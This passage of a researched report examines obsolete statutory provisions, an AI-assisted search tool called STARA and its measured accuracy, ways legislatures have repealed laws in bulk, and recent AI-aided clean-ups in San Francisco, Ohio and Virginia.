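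A broad keyword filter usually cuts the code down to several thousand candidate provisions, which saves money, but the user can switch it off and pay to search everything. A language model then takes the candidates one at a time, decides whether each meets the criteria, gives its reasons and extracts the details. The published tests used Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. The user can mark wrong answers and run the search again with those provisions as examples.

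### How well it worked

The researchers used STARA to run three searches for which people had already made lists of provisions. They measured recall, the share of the provisions on those lists that STARA found, and precision, the share of STARA's results that were correct.

| Search | Already listed | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
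| Sections creating federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

The old list of required reports came from the Clerk of the House of Representatives, who publishes one every year. STARA found almost five times as many sections requiring reports as that list contained. One section can require several reports, and RegLab's *STARA Datasets* gives a total of 10,954 separate requirements.

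The search for commissions took 20 minutes and cost $0.86 in computing. To estimate the time and cost of a manual search, the researchers had two city employees search part of the code for about two hours. One found 21 of the 35 known commissions there and the other found 30. At that speed, a full manual search would take 8 to 13.5 hours and cost about $3,000. The $0.86 does not include the time city lawyers spent agreeing on a definition and checking the results, so the saving is smaller than it looks, though still large.

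The recall figures are probably too high because they measure only how many of the provisions already found by people STARA also finds. The old list of crimes came from a keyword search, and STARA normally uses a keyword filter too, so both could miss a crime with very unusual wording, and it wouldn't be counted as a miss. Surani and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of misses may overlap. One way to measure the overlap would be to run STARA without the filter and compare the results.

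The precision figures are based on 50 results for each search. For crimes, one of the 50 was wrong, so the true error rate could be as high as about 10 per cent. The errors are probably mostly among the new finds, because researchers had already tested the method behind the old list. If 2 per cent of all 1,983 results are wrong and every error is a new find, about 40 of the 514 new finds are not crimes, which would leave more than 470 that the earlier study did not have.

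In another test, the same language model had only basic instructions and none of the added context. It still found 99 per cent of the known crimes, but only 58 per cent of its results were correct. It had trouble telling crimes from civil penalties and disciplinary measures. Better instructions raised that share to 76 per cent, and adding the lead-ins and provisos as context raised it to 96 per cent.

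The researchers also asked for each crime's prohibited conduct, severity and penalty. The bare model got all of these completely right for 28 per cent of provisions and the full system for 76 per cent, so about a quarter of the full system's descriptions still had something missing or wrong. A programmer can use STARA to find crimes in the code, but should check the statute before encoding one. RegLab gives users of its datasets much the same advice.

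On the same task, STARA found about seven times as many crimes as the best of three commercial AI research tools, according to Surani and colleagues. Google's Deep Research found 282 and OpenAI's found 84. A specialised tool from the legal publisher Westlaw cited 121 provisions that do not exist. These early versions were built to collect and summarise a few good sources, which is the wrong approach when the task is to find everything. Newer AI agents, which can write and run their own programs to work through a whole code, would probably do much better.

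STARA correctly listed the President's reorganisation plan as a required report. But the plan was due in early February 2019, so the provision is obsolete unless the President never sent it. Surani and colleagues tested only whether STARA could find all the reporting duties in a code, which is much easier than finding the ones that no longer apply.

### What counts as code rot

Ho and colleagues define code rot as "the accumulation of statutory provisions that no longer perform their intended legal function", whatever anyone thinks of the policy. A popular campaign-finance law therefore counts as code rot to the extent that the courts have disabled it, while a law that still works doesn't count, even if it is unpopular. The definition also doesn't depend on the size of the code, so a legislature could halve its code and be left with a larger share of code rot if it repealed mostly working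 provisions.

The definition covers provisions that have lost their legal force and provisions that are still binding but do nothing useful. Ho and colleagues trace these to five kinds of change, as well as to general neglect, which occurs because legislators get little credit for upkeep.

A higher law can make a lower one obsolete. Chapter 24 of San Francisco's Administrative Code sets up a redevelopment agency under a California law. The state abolished all such agencies in 2012, but the chapter is still there. Although this is a very clear case of obsolescence, the state also made rules for successor agencies to wind up the old ones' affairs, so a careful lawyer would check that no successor still relies on anything in Chapter 24 before deleting it.

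A court ruling can make a law obsolete without removing its text. During the Cold War, New York required its education authorities to report on disciplinary action against "subversive" teachers. According to Ho and colleagues, the Supreme Court struck down the loyalty scheme behind this duty in 1967, in *Keyishian v. Board of Regents*, but the duty itself remains in the Education Law. A search limited to provisions that courts have struck down might miss the reporting requirement, because it became obsolete when a different provision was struck down.

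Legislators can also add rules until nobody can keep track of them. New Jersey's unemployment insurance regulations run to more than 7,000 pages, and the state's labour commissioner complained in 2022 that federal requirements had changed 30 times in two years.

A law can become obsolete because officials stop enforcing it, as with San Francisco's pine bread boxes, or because the thing it regulates dies out. San Francisco still forbids playing trick-of-the-loop, an old fairground betting game, for money. The ban is valid and would apply if somebody started a game, but the game has died out.

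The unemployment rules fit the definition least well. Each rule may do what its drafters wanted, but together there are too many. Deleting a chapter on a defunct agency affects no one, while cutting 7,000 pages of benefit rules requires deciding who gets paid, how soon, and how much fraud to tolerate. Ho and colleagues accept that legislators create some conflicts and ambiguities on purpose as a compromise, but they still count the worst tangles as rot. It would be safer to leave this category out of a list of provisions to repeal without a policy fight.

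### Signs of obsolescence and their traps

The wording of Chapter 24 does not show that the agency no longer exists. Obsolete provisions generally contain no sign in their text that they are obsolete, so a search for them has to rely on indirect signs, each of which is sometimes misleading.

Age is the easiest sign that a law is obsolete to check, and one of the least reliable. The Administrative Procedure Act dates from 1946, but federal agencies constantly use its central rules on consulting the public before making regulations, and those rules have hardly changed. By contrast, a 2005 law requires a yearly report to Congress on getting presidential $1 coins into circulation. The Treasury stopped minting the coins for circulation at the end of 2011, and the programme had ended entirely by 2016.

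Old-fashioned language is a slightly better clue. A section in the federal title on Indians requires the Commissioner of Indian Affairs to compile the relevant statutes for "Indian agents and inspectors". Indian agents no longer exist, so a search for outdated job titles would correctly flag the section. But the same search would also flag every other section that mentions the Commissioner, a post that still exists under a different title. It became Deputy Commissioner in 1981 and Director in 2003. The Director may well use some of the Commissioner's powers every week.

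A court decision against a law is not conclusive evidence that the law is obsolete, because American courts cannot delete a statute. They order officials not to enforce it, or decide how courts will apply it, and the words stay in the code. In 1973 the Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade* made many state abortion bans unenforceable. The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and in some states prosecutors could again consider using bans that the legislature had never repealed. Ho and colleagues point out that a law's enforceability can change in this way without legislative action.

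A program that deleted those bans in 1973 would have been wrong in 2022, and one that kept applying them would have been wrong for the 49 years in between. It would be better to keep the provision in the database, mark it inactive and record the decision responsible, so that a lawyer knows to review it if a court overrules that decision. Repeal is also less neutral in such cases than it looks, because legislators had good reason to keep an old ban if they hoped the Supreme Court would change its mind, and to repeal it if they feared that.

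Disuse is weaker evidence than a court decision that a law is obsolete, because American courts rarely void a law for going unused. Ho and colleagues nevertheless think that prosecutors would probably fail to get convictions under many very old criminal laws. They may be right, since a judge or jury can find other reasons to acquit, but that doesn't help a shopkeeper who wants to know in advance whether a forgotten rule still applies.

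The coin report is the opposite case, a provision in regular use that no longer has a purpose. The Federal Reserve files the report every year and, since 2012, has used it to recommend that Congress abolish the requirement. Any test based on whether people comply would fail to identify this law as obsolete.

Surani and colleagues tried a test of that kind on other reports. STARA had identified 1,119 that agencies must release to the public. Only 42 were on the official website, and only 98 were mentioned in the Congressional Record. The researchers searched for a sample of 55 missing reports and found 12 elsewhere online. They conclude that agencies never file most of these reports, but the evidence shows only that the reports are hard to find. An agency may have sent a report straight to a committee, or may have ignored a duty that Congress still cares about. When a report is missing, it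 is worth calling the agency, which may know right away whether anyone wants it.

### Checking what a tool flags

Suppose, for illustration, that a state's code has 20,000 provisions, of which 800 are obsolete. A tool that flagged 95 per cent of the obsolete provisions and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest would sound good.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolete | 760 | 40 | 800 |
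| Still working | 960 | 18,240 | 19,200 |
| Total | 1,720 | 18,280 | 20,000 |

The tool flags 1,720 provisions, but only 760 of them (44 per cent) are obsolete. The code contains 24 times as many working provisions as obsolete ones, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. A legislature that repealed everything on the list would also repeal 960 provisions that are still working.

The list would still save a lot of work. If a lawyer needs 15 minutes for each provision, reviewing the flagged ones would take 430 hours, or about 11 working weeks, compared with 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years, for the whole code.

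To make the list more accurate, the designers should reduce false alarms first. Cutting the share of provisions still in force that the tool wrongly flags from 5 to 1 per cent would raise the proportion of correct flags from 44 to 80 per cent. Raising the share of obsolete provisions that the tool finds from 95 to 99 per cent would raise it only to 45 per cent.

STARA's results for crimes suggest that such low rates are possible. It made about 40 mistakes among some 46,000 sections that create no crime, a rate of less than 0.1 per cent. But a section that creates a crime usually gives some sign of it in its own words or in the definitions and lead-ins that STARA attaches. Recognising Chapter 24 as obsolete requires information about what California did in 2012, and recognising the coin report as obsolete requires information about what the Treasury did in 2011. A language model may already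 have this information or could look it up, but the published tests give no error rate for this kind of question.

The 40 obsolete provisions that the tool missed are much harder to deal with. They are scattered among 18,240 working ones, so only about one unflagged provision in 457 is obsolete. If reviewers checked a random 100 of the unflagged provisions, they would find no obsolete ones about four times out of five, and might well conclude the tool had missed nothing. Running the same tool again would probably miss most of the same provisions. A different method, such as asking each agency which of its duties no longer make sense, has a better chance of finding them.

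If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of the 960 false alarms, 48 working provisions would end up in the repeal bill. Missing an obsolete provision leaves the law as it was, but repealing a working one could deprive somebody of a licence, a benefit or a legal defence. So reviewers should reject a flag when in doubt. Compliance software needs a different default. If it stopped applying all 1,720 flagged rules until lawyers had reviewed them, 960 working rules would go unchecked. It could keep applying them in the meantime and tell the user that a rule's status is in question.

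Reviewers would get through the list faster if the tool had to give a specific reason for each flag, such as a later statute, a court decision or the date a programme ended, because a lawyer can often check such a reason in a few minutes. Agencies know more about daily practice, so San Francisco's lawyers asked city departments about every reporting duty that the city could amend. If the tool flags a law only because nobody has enforced it for decades, as with the bread boxes, checking cannot show that the law is obsolete, and elected officials have to decide whether they still want it.

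## Ways to repeal many laws at once

After lawyers have checked a list of obsolete laws, a legislature still has to repeal them, and it has no time to pass a separate bill for each. Legislatures have used four methods to repeal laws in bulk. They can repeal a list of laws that lawyers have reviewed one by one. They can pass a keep-list repeal, which repeals every law of a given class except those on a list. They can set a date on which a class of laws expires unless renewed. Or they can enact a new text and repeal everything it replaces.

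These methods differ most in what happens to a law that nobody noticed. Suppose reviewers of the imaginary state code, with its 800 obsolete provisions and 19,200 working ones, overlook 1 per cent of whatever they are looking for. If they are listing obsolete provisions to repeal, 8 of these stay in the code and do about as little harm as before. If they are listing working provisions to keep, 192 lapse by accident.

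### Reviewed lists

The British programme dates from 1965, when an Act gave two official law-reform bodies, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, a duty to propose the repeal of "obsolete and unnecessary enactments". Parliament has since passed 19 special repeal bills, according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Background to statute law revision*. The bills repealed more than 3,000 whole Acts and parts of thousands of others.

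For each bill, the commissions research the laws that might be repealed, consult people who might still rely on them, and publish a report with a draft bill. Anyone who wants a law repealed has to justify it, and if there is doubt, the law stays. According to the Law Commission's *Statute law repeals*, the purpose is to save lawyers' time and to stop obsolete laws that "masquerade as live law" from misleading people.

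This method's weakness is that a finished list has no effect until Parliament acts on it. The Law Commission's *Statute Law Repeals 20th Report*, which the commissions sent to the government in June 2015, recommends repealing more than 200 Acts. The oldest provision it would repeal is from the Statute of Marlborough of 1267. More than eleven years later, Parliament still has not passed the draft bill, and the count of bills on the Law Commission's website is still 19. Somebody will probably have to recheck the Acts before Parliament repeals them, because a newer statute may now refer to one of them.

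India has moved much faster. Since 2014 its parliament has repealed more than 1,500 national Acts, using bills that name each one in a schedule. But roughly half were appropriation Acts, which authorise government spending for a particular year. Many others only amended another Act, and under Indian law the amendments survive when the amending Act is repealed. Repealing such laws is safe and shortens the statute book, but it changes almost nobody's duties and would make little difference to a programmer encoding Indian labour law.

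### Keep-lists in Ireland and West Germany

Ireland kept most of its older law when it became independent in December 1922. By 2007, according to The Irish Times' *Laws dating back to 1066 to be repealed*, the government was complaining that people were in theory bound by laws they could not find. The Attorney General's office had reviewed 26,371 old statutes and classed 9,266 as already repealed and 12,557 as not applicable to Ireland, which left 4,548.

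Section 2 of Ireland's *Statute Law Revision Act 2007* (Irish Statute Book, 2007) repeals every public statute from before independence unless a schedule lists it as kept. A second schedule lists the repealed public statutes only for ease of reference, so a public statute in neither schedule is also repealed. Private and local Acts stay in force unless they are on the second schedule's reviewed list.

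The keep-list had 1,348 Acts when a minister presented the bill to the Irish parliament in February 2007 (Oireachtas, 2007). The government meant to repeal those eventually too, and re-enact them in modern form where necessary.

In April it had to add 12 more. Standard reference tables recorded all 12 as repealed, so they had never been candidates for the list. Lawyers then rechecked the Acts that had supposedly repealed them and found that parts of the old Acts had survived, in some cases because of a savings clause, which protects rights, duties and pending cases when a law ends. A minister told the Oireachtas (2007) that one of the 12 was the Roads Act 1765. Without the late amendment, the general repeal would have ended whatever was left of these Acts, even though Ireland had reviewed its statutes unusually thoroughly.

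West Germany began publishing the laws it would keep ten years before it repealed the rest. Its federal law was scattered through the official gazettes of several earlier states, going back to the North German Confederation of the 1860s. In 1957 a committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, proposed a law under which officials would identify the laws still in force and publish them by subject in a special part of the gazette. The collection came out between 1958 and 1969, according to IALS's *Bundesgesetzblatt [Federal Legal gazette]*, a guide from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London. A closing law of December 1968 repealed the older provisions that the collection had left out.

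Anyone who depended on an old law had years to look for it in the published parts and complain if it was missing. But the collection showed the law as it stood at the end of 1963, so it was five years out of date when the repeal took effect.

### Italy's guillotine

Italy set a date for repealing its old laws before it had listed which ones to keep. A law of November 2005 gave the government two years to survey the law in force, and two more to issue decrees naming the pre-1970 laws that it considered indispensable. One year later, on 16 December 2010, all other national legislation from before 1970 would lapse, except for codes, treaty laws and several other classes. Italians called this cutoff the *ghigliottina* (guillotine) and the whole programme *taglia-leggi* (law-cutter).

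Italian ministries had to ask to keep the laws they needed, because any law that no ministry mentioned lapsed. A 2011 report to parliament, published by the Camera dei deputati, the lower house, describes how they responded. The transport ministry asked to save 83 of the 5,000 or so acts in its field on a draft repeal list. The culture ministry asked to save 349, including old decrees accepting gifts and bequests, which are the state's proof that it owns the buildings it was given. The finance ministry could not supply a list of laws for the guillotine, partly because no database held the provisions that one of its departments applied.

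The first keep-list had 3,236 acts, and corrections in December 2010 cut it to 2,806. The government also decided to repeal as many laws as possible by name, because, as the minister for simplification put it, the guillotine alone would be a repeal "in the dark". The draft list of laws to repeal named 71,063 acts. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, objected that many of the royal decrees on that list were not legislation at all. The final version named about 35,000 acts.

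It still contained serious mistakes. The Camera dei deputati report mentions laws on juvenile courts, bills of exchange and the use of Italian in court offices, which the government saved with correction notices in the official gazette. Parliament had to save two pension laws and two laws on cooperatives.

The guillotine itself caused a different problem. A 1962 food-safety law was on neither the keep-list nor the repeal list, and lawyers argued over whether it was still in force. In January 2011 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for criminal cases, decided that it was, apparently mainly because the law's title mentioned a consolidated text on health, and consolidated texts were exempt. The mistake with the juvenile courts law came to light within weeks because anyone could find that law on the repeal list, but the food law's status couldn't be checked that way and needed a ruling.

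This is a particular problem for software. A database of Italian law has to show the 1962 law as either in force or repealed, and before the ruling, its editors would have had to guess which.

Even the total number of repeals is uncertain. The minister for simplification, Roberto Calderoli, told the lower house that the programme had repealed more than 410,000 measures and left only 10,000 laws, according to Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site. But Italy adopted only 204,272 normative acts between 1861 and April 2023, and had expressly repealed 94,062 of them, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Abrogazione di atti normativi prerepubblicani del periodo 1861-1946* (2025). Calderoli was presumably counting administrative decisions as well as laws.

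In 2025 the Senate approved the repeal of more than 30,000 further acts from before 1946, as Cuneodice's *Addio, regio decreto. Approvata l’abrogazione di oltre 30mila norme prerepubblicane* reported. Many are royal decrees, which may be either legislation or regulations, and the guillotine applied only to legislation. Fifteen years after the guillotine, Italy went back to using a reviewed list. Officials examined each act and separated those that no longer had any effect from those that needed consolidating and those that might still matter, such as decrees on treaties and military land rights. The bill repeals only the first group.

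### The repeal of the paramilitary ban

Italy's most notorious repeal involved a law that the government had just decided to keep. The law, a decree of February 1948, bans military-style associations with political aims, and organisers face one to ten years in prison. The government listed it as indispensable in December 2009. Three months later, it included the decree among more than 1,000 laws to be repealed under a new military code.

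The code took effect on 9 October 2010. At the time, 36 members of the Green Shirts, a group linked to the Northern League party, were on trial in Verona under the ban. Calderoli belonged to the same party, and his department had sponsored the code jointly with the defence ministry.

The October repeal may have been an accident. According to Blitz Quotidiano, an adviser to the defence minister said the ban was on the list by mistake, and the ministry confirmed this publicly on 22 October. The ministry wanted to publish a correction notice, but Calderoli's department refused. Calderoli told parliament that the ministry's own drafting committee had dropped the ban on purpose, and accused the committee's chairman of lying. He argued that correction notices were only for misprints and similar slips. He also pointed out that he had saved the ban in 2009, when he could have let it lapse, which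 counts in his favour. His argument about correction notices is weaker, since the government used them a few months later to save the juvenile courts law.

On 10 December the Verona judges asked the Constitutional Court whether the October repeal was valid. Three days later, the government repealed the ban again by striking it off the keep-list, shortly before the guillotine took effect. This can hardly have been an oversight, even though the same decree struck off 466 acts, most of which the military code had already repealed. The defence ministry had been calling the October repeal a mistake for seven weeks, and leaving one entry on the list would have been easy.

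A valid repeal would have ended the trial at once, because in Italy the repeal of a crime also benefits people who committed it earlier. In 2011 the Constitutional Court sent the question back so that the Verona judges could consider the December repeal too. The judges referred it again on 25 February 2012, one day after a new government had restored the ban. Scoletta (2014), in *La sentenza n. 5/2014 della Corte costituzionale*, explains that the restored ban could not affect the trial, because a defendant benefits from the most lenient law in force at any time since the offence, even if a stricter law has since replaced it.

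In January 2014 the Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 5/2014* (2014) struck down both repeals. Parliament had authorised the government to remove obsolete laws, and the ban was not obsolete, since people were on trial under it. The ruling left the trial judges to decide the consequences for the defendants.

By then the dispute had held up the Verona case for three years. The defendants were already talking about claiming damages in 2012, according to VareseNews' *Processo alle “camicie verdi”, Cavallin* (2012). In 2016, almost 20 years after the affair began, a court cleared Green Shirts whom a prosecutor in Bergamo had wanted to try on the same charge. VareseNews' *Camicie verdi”, dopo l’assoluzione il risarcimento* (2017) reported that they later received €7,360 each for the delay. Whether the repeals had anything to do with the acquittals is unclear.

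### Expiry by date

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless somebody renews it. In 2022 the British government proposed one for the thousands of rules of European origin that the United Kingdom had kept when it left the European Union. The bill would have ended most of them on 31 December 2023 unless ministers saved or replaced them.

Ministers did not know how many rules there were. Their public list grew from about 2,400 entries in mid-2022 to about 4,800 the following May, as officials found more in the archives. Under the blanket deadline, any rule they missed would have lapsed without anyone deciding that it should. The government dropped that deadline in May 2023, and the Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023 instead revokes a reviewed list of just under 600 rules.

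The US state of Idaho let its regulations expire, though nobody had planned it. They lapse every year unless the legislature renews them, which had long been a formality. In April 2019 the two houses quarrelled and adjourned without passing the renewal bill, so the entire regulatory code, 736 chapters and about 8,200 pages, was due to lapse on 1 July.

Governor Brad Little treated this as an opportunity to cut regulations. State agencies had less than three months to decide which rules they still wanted, reissue those as temporary rules and let the others lapse. This shifted the usual burden of proof from critics of a regulation to the officials who wanted to keep it. The legislature took no part in choosing which rules to keep.

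Idaho avoided a gap in its law because all its regulations were in one published code and the executive could reissue them overnight. British ministers could also have saved rules by decree, but they did not have a complete list of them.

### Replacing the whole text

Justinian replaced the old law with a new text, and the United States Congress did the same in 1874. Commissioners had gathered the federal statutes in force on 1 December 1873 and arranged them by subject. Congress enacted the result as the Revised Statutes and repealed the earlier Acts that the new text covered.

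The revision was not supposed to change the meaning of the law, and Congress had hired a lawyer to remove changes the commissioners had introduced. But the old Acts no longer had any force, so any changes that remained were now law.

One change had large effects a century later. An Act of 1871 let people sue anyone who used state authority to deprive them of rights under the Constitution. The new text changed this to rights under "the Constitution and laws". In *Maine v. Thiboutot* (1980), the Supreme Court relied on the added words to let people sue over breaches of ordinary federal statutes, in that case one on welfare payments. The dissenting judges argued that the revisers had never meant to create such a right.

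In 1875 and 1877, Congress passed Acts correcting the 1874 text. A new edition in 1878 was more convenient to use, but Congress did not enact it as law. The corrected 1874 text therefore remained authoritative, meaning that it prevailed wherever the two differed.

The drafters of a replacement have to account for every old rule, and nobody can check all their work when the body of law is large. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel limits the risk of mistakes by replacing one title of the United States Code at a time. A replacement would give programmers a single consistent text to automate, but they would also encode the drafters' mistakes.

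### Safeguards

If San Francisco repeals its bread-box rule on 1 July, a savings clause can settle whether a shop fined in June still has to pay. English law and American federal law both have a general savings clause, under which penalties already incurred stand and pending cases continue unless the repealing Act provides otherwise. The Verona trial could have continued under such a clause despite the repeal. Italy's rule favours the defendant, so a mistaken repeal of a crime does more damage there.

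Savings clauses also protect what people have gained from a law. Italy's 2025 bill preserves the effects of one-off decisions in the decrees it repeals, so a town does not lose a building when the decree accepting it is repealed. According to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Statute Law Repeals*, their 2015 draft bill also has a schedule of savings.

A bulk repeal can also remove an older savings clause. A 1944 decree dissolved Italy's fascist trade unions, but one of its articles kept their collective agreements in force. The decree seemed to have done its job, and the 2010 list repealed all of it, including that article. Parliament restored the article in July 2011, according to a later report from the Camera dei deputati. Before repealing a law that has done its job, lawyers should check whether any part of it still keeps something else in force.

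Another safeguard keeps a clean-up from reviving laws that were repealed long ago. Suppose a 1950 law repealed a 1920 law, and a legislature now repeals the 1950 law as spent. Under the old English common law, the 1920 law would have revived. Statutes in Britain and the United States now prevent this unless the new Act expressly revives the older law.

The same rule makes mistakes harder to undo, since repealing a mistaken repeal does not by itself bring the old law back. The legislature also has to state that the law returns and from what date. Italy's Council of State gave similar advice in 2011, explaining that repealing a repeal normally affects only the future.

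Delayed commencement, which means leaving time between passing a repeal and putting it into effect, gives people a chance to object. In December 2008 Italy listed about 28,900 old acts for repeal a year later, according to the government's *Relazione illustrativa dlgs salva leggi*. Within that year it took 861 of them (3 per cent) off the list, including many laws on the boundaries and names of towns. Some withdrawals may have been only a precaution, but 3 per cent is a high rate for acts the government had already judged obsolete, and it excludes mistakes that nobody caught.

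Delaying the date a code takes effect helps only if someone uses the time to find mistakes. The official gazette published the military code in May 2010, five months before it took effect, and the defence ministry asked for a correction with eight days left.

Finally, a government needs a quick way to restore a law. Italy's 2005 law let the government amend the keep-list, but that list was for laws that should remain in force, so it could hardly be used to restore one that had lapsed. The 2005 law gave the government no power to correct the list of named repeals. Parliament had to put the pension laws into an urgent bill and backdate their return to 16 December 2010. It would have been better to give the government perhaps two years in which to restore any law repealed by mistake, subject to a vote in parliament. Even with that power, the government could not safely backdate the return of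 a criminal offence.

Backdating also complicates automated compliance. A program that checked a pension in January 2011 would have treated the pension laws as repealed. A few months later, the correct answer for that January was that they had been in force. Software therefore needs to record both when a law applied and when each change to its status became known, so that people can explain the program's earlier answers.

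### Choosing a method

For most codes a reviewed list is the best choice, because an obsolete law left off the list does little harm. The main argument for the other methods has been that reviewing every law takes too long. Search tools such as STARA weaken that argument by making a complete survey much less work.

| Method | Who must make the case | A law nobody noticed | Best suited to | Most important safeguard |
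|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed list | Whoever wants the law repealed | Stays in force | Most codes, if the legislature will find time for the bill | A promised date for the vote |
| Keep-list repeal | Whoever wants the law kept | Lapses | An old, closed class of laws, after a complete survey | Publishing the list long before the repeal |
| Expiry by date | Whoever wants the law renewed | Lapses on the date | Regulations in one complete code that an agency can reissue quickly | A complete list before anyone sets the date |
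| Replacement | The drafters, for every old rule | Lapses if the new text covers its subject | One badly tangled subject at a time | A table matching each old section to its new one |

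## What AI-assisted clean-ups have removed

Several American governments have used AI to help find laws and regulations to repeal. They have mostly removed requirements for unread reports and rules that were duplicated or obsolete, and officials found much of this without AI. Four of these efforts were far enough along by December 2026 to compare.

| | What went | Who found it | What the AI added | Who checked | Benefit |
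|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Up to 174 reporting duties, some only reduced | A search tool, then city departments | A full list of the reports | City attorneys, departments, supervisors | Not yet measured |
| Ohio | About 930 rules and 2.3 million words | Largely the agencies | Unclear | Agency officials | State projections |
| Virginia | Over 35% of requirements "streamlined" | Agency staff, over three years | A late pilot, share unknown | Agency staff | State estimate of $1.4 billion a year |
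| Federal DOGE tools | Unclear | The tools | Recommendations to keep or delete | Agency staff | None shown |

### San Francisco's commissions

In November 2024 San Francisco voted on two rival measures about its commissions, boards and advisory bodies. Proposition D would have cut them to at most 65, while Proposition E would create a task force to recommend cuts. Nobody knew how many there were. The city attorney's office had a long list from manual searches but suspected it was incomplete.

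RegLab ran STARA over the city's codes and its resolutions since 2000. The search found more than 30 bodies missing from the office's own list, on which Ho and colleagues count 113 (111 in the published test). City attorneys checked each result. Voters rejected Proposition D and passed Proposition E, so the new task force could start from the list.

In early 2026 the task force recommended ending or merging more than 40 per cent of 152 bodies (Local News Matters, 2026). By March the supervisors, the city's legislators, seemed unlikely to adopt many of the recommendations (Maripuu, 2026). People still disagreed about which bodies to keep, even though the city now had a record of them all.

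### Reports that nobody read

The city attorney's office and RegLab then looked for provisions that would be easier to repeal. They searched for municipal fees, clauses the city must put in its contracts, and minimum staffing levels. Each search quickly showed whether there were 50 provisions to review or 5,000, and whether lawyers could change one without rewriting others.

The clean-up focused on reports that local law requires city departments to write. Department heads had complained about these reports for years, and lawyers can usually delete a reporting requirement without changing related rules. A permit requirement is much harder to remove because other rules depend on it.

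STARA found 528 required reports. San Francisco had required roughly 177 in 2000, according to the City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). The supervisors could not change 40 of the 528 requirements, mostly because those were in the city charter or came from ballot measures. Attorneys took the other 488 to the departments responsible and asked whether anyone still wrote each report, whether it repeated another one, and whether it was still useful.

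In many cases the department had not known about the duty. This is the best evidence that the search added something, because staff could not have reported these duties themselves. Departments also spotted reports that looked obsolete but still mattered. David Chiu, the city attorney, said his office would never have undertaken the project without the tool.

The office had a bill about two months after the idea first came up. As introduced on 5 June 2025, it would have deleted 140 reports and modified 34, together 36 per cent of those the supervisors could change. One of the 140 was a report every two years on zones for newspaper racks, although the city had removed all the racks. Another, due by December 2018, was about plans to name an airport terminal after Harvey Milk.

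The Planning Department told the supervisors that it wasn't producing about half of its recurring reports and knew of no complaints. Even the reports it did write seem to have had few readers. One from April 2023 overstated evictions in the city by 1,600 homes, or roughly 40 per cent, and apparently nobody noticed. That is good evidence that people weren't reading the report, though some might see the error as a reason to read it more carefully.

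### From bill to ordinance

The departments chose which of their own reports to propose for deletion in the bill. They were well placed to know which ones were useless, but their officials also had the most to gain from deletions, because supervisors and residents use these reports to monitor the departments.

In the last two weeks before the vote, according to Mission Local, the supervisors restored reports on sexual harassment and on the number of small businesses that city case managers had served. They also restored a requirement that the police and the district attorney share domestic violence data with the Department on the Status of Women. STARA had correctly identified all of these as required reports, but the departments and the supervisors disagreed on the separate question of whether the city still needed them.

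By then the bill ran to 362 pages. In June 2026 Angela Calvillo, the board's clerk, told a committee that she could not review and accurately summarise it in two days, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Supervisor Myrna Melgar said she had relied on Claude, Anthropic's language model, to understand the changes. She agreed with their substance but voted no, partly because she thought dropping some reports was a policy decision. Supervisor Shamann Walton complained that everyone but the public had had a chance to weigh in. That was an overstatement, since the Planning Commission had held a public hearing on the planning reports, but few residents are likely to have read the whole bill.

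Melgar was right that some of the changes were policy changes. The ordinance moved the city's audit of its surveillance technology from every year to every five years, over Supervisor Jackie Fielder's objections. It also replaced quarterly figures on building, health, fire and planning violations with annual ones. A yearly audit that still works doesn't meet Ho and colleagues' own definition of code rot.

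The supervisors passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 4 on 14 July 2026 and gave it final approval on 21 July. The number of reports it removed is uncertain. Ho and colleagues write that 174 were deleted or consolidated, which matches the total in the bill as introduced, but they also write that supervisors had some reports reinstated. The Public Press reports that about 140 were eliminated, which is the number of deletions in the original bill. Both figures probably date from June 2025, and the true ones are probably a little lower.

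Ho and colleagues built STARA, so they have an interest in its success. They describe the Planning Department's plan to move staff to more useful work but give no figure for the hours saved, which could hardly have been known a few weeks after the vote. They also compare the 2026 ordinance with one from 2023 that was also meant to reduce reporting, which eliminated two reports and created a new one. The 2026 ordinance clearly did far more.

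The ordinance did much less for automated compliance, because city departments had to write the reports, not businesses or landlords. Software that checked whether shops were following city law would have given almost the same results before and after the ordinance took effect.

### Ohio's lottery tickets

Ohio started earlier, in 2020, when its lieutenant governor, Jon Husted, launched a review of the state's regulations with RegExplorer, a tool from the consulting firm Deloitte that predates modern language models. RegExplorer searches for keywords, groups similar sections and follows citations from one rule to another, so it should be good at finding duplicates and broken references.

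Husted said the tool had let Ohio remove 2.2 million words and nearly 900 rules. By the state's annual report for 2024, the totals were about 2.3 million words and 930 rules. Ho and colleagues found that nearly all of the removed words came from university policies, which the universities already publish, and from building and fire codes, which the state publishes elsewhere. Three quarters of the 930 rules were either rules for instant lottery games that Ohio no longer ran (517) or duplicate horse-racing rules (179).

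The Lottery Commission helped identify the discontinued games, some of which had ended more than ten years earlier. It presumably already knew which games it still sold, so it is hard to see what the AI contributed in this case.

The change with the clearest benefit let Ohio's tax department contact taxpayers electronically instead of sending 600,000 pieces of certified mail a year. The state expected this to save $3.4 million annually. Ho and colleagues think the agencies found this and similar changes themselves. In 2021 Husted announced a package of reforms that he credited to AI, with projected savings of $44 million over ten years. If the package included the tax change, that change would account for about $34 million of the total.

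The US health department used the same tool in 2019 and found nearly 300 broken citations in its regulations. It corrected many of them a year later and called this a first step, but Ho and colleagues found no later reference to the project in the federal government's official record of regulations. Correcting citations may help automation more than deleting lottery rules, because a program that follows cross-references gets stuck at each broken one.

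### Virginia and its defenders

People did most of the work in Virginia's clean-up, which has drawn wide attention as a model of AI-assisted reform. In 2022 Governor Glenn Youngkin created an Office of Regulatory Management and told it to cut the state's regulatory requirements by 25 per cent. For three years, coordinators at 66 agencies reviewed their regulations provision by provision.

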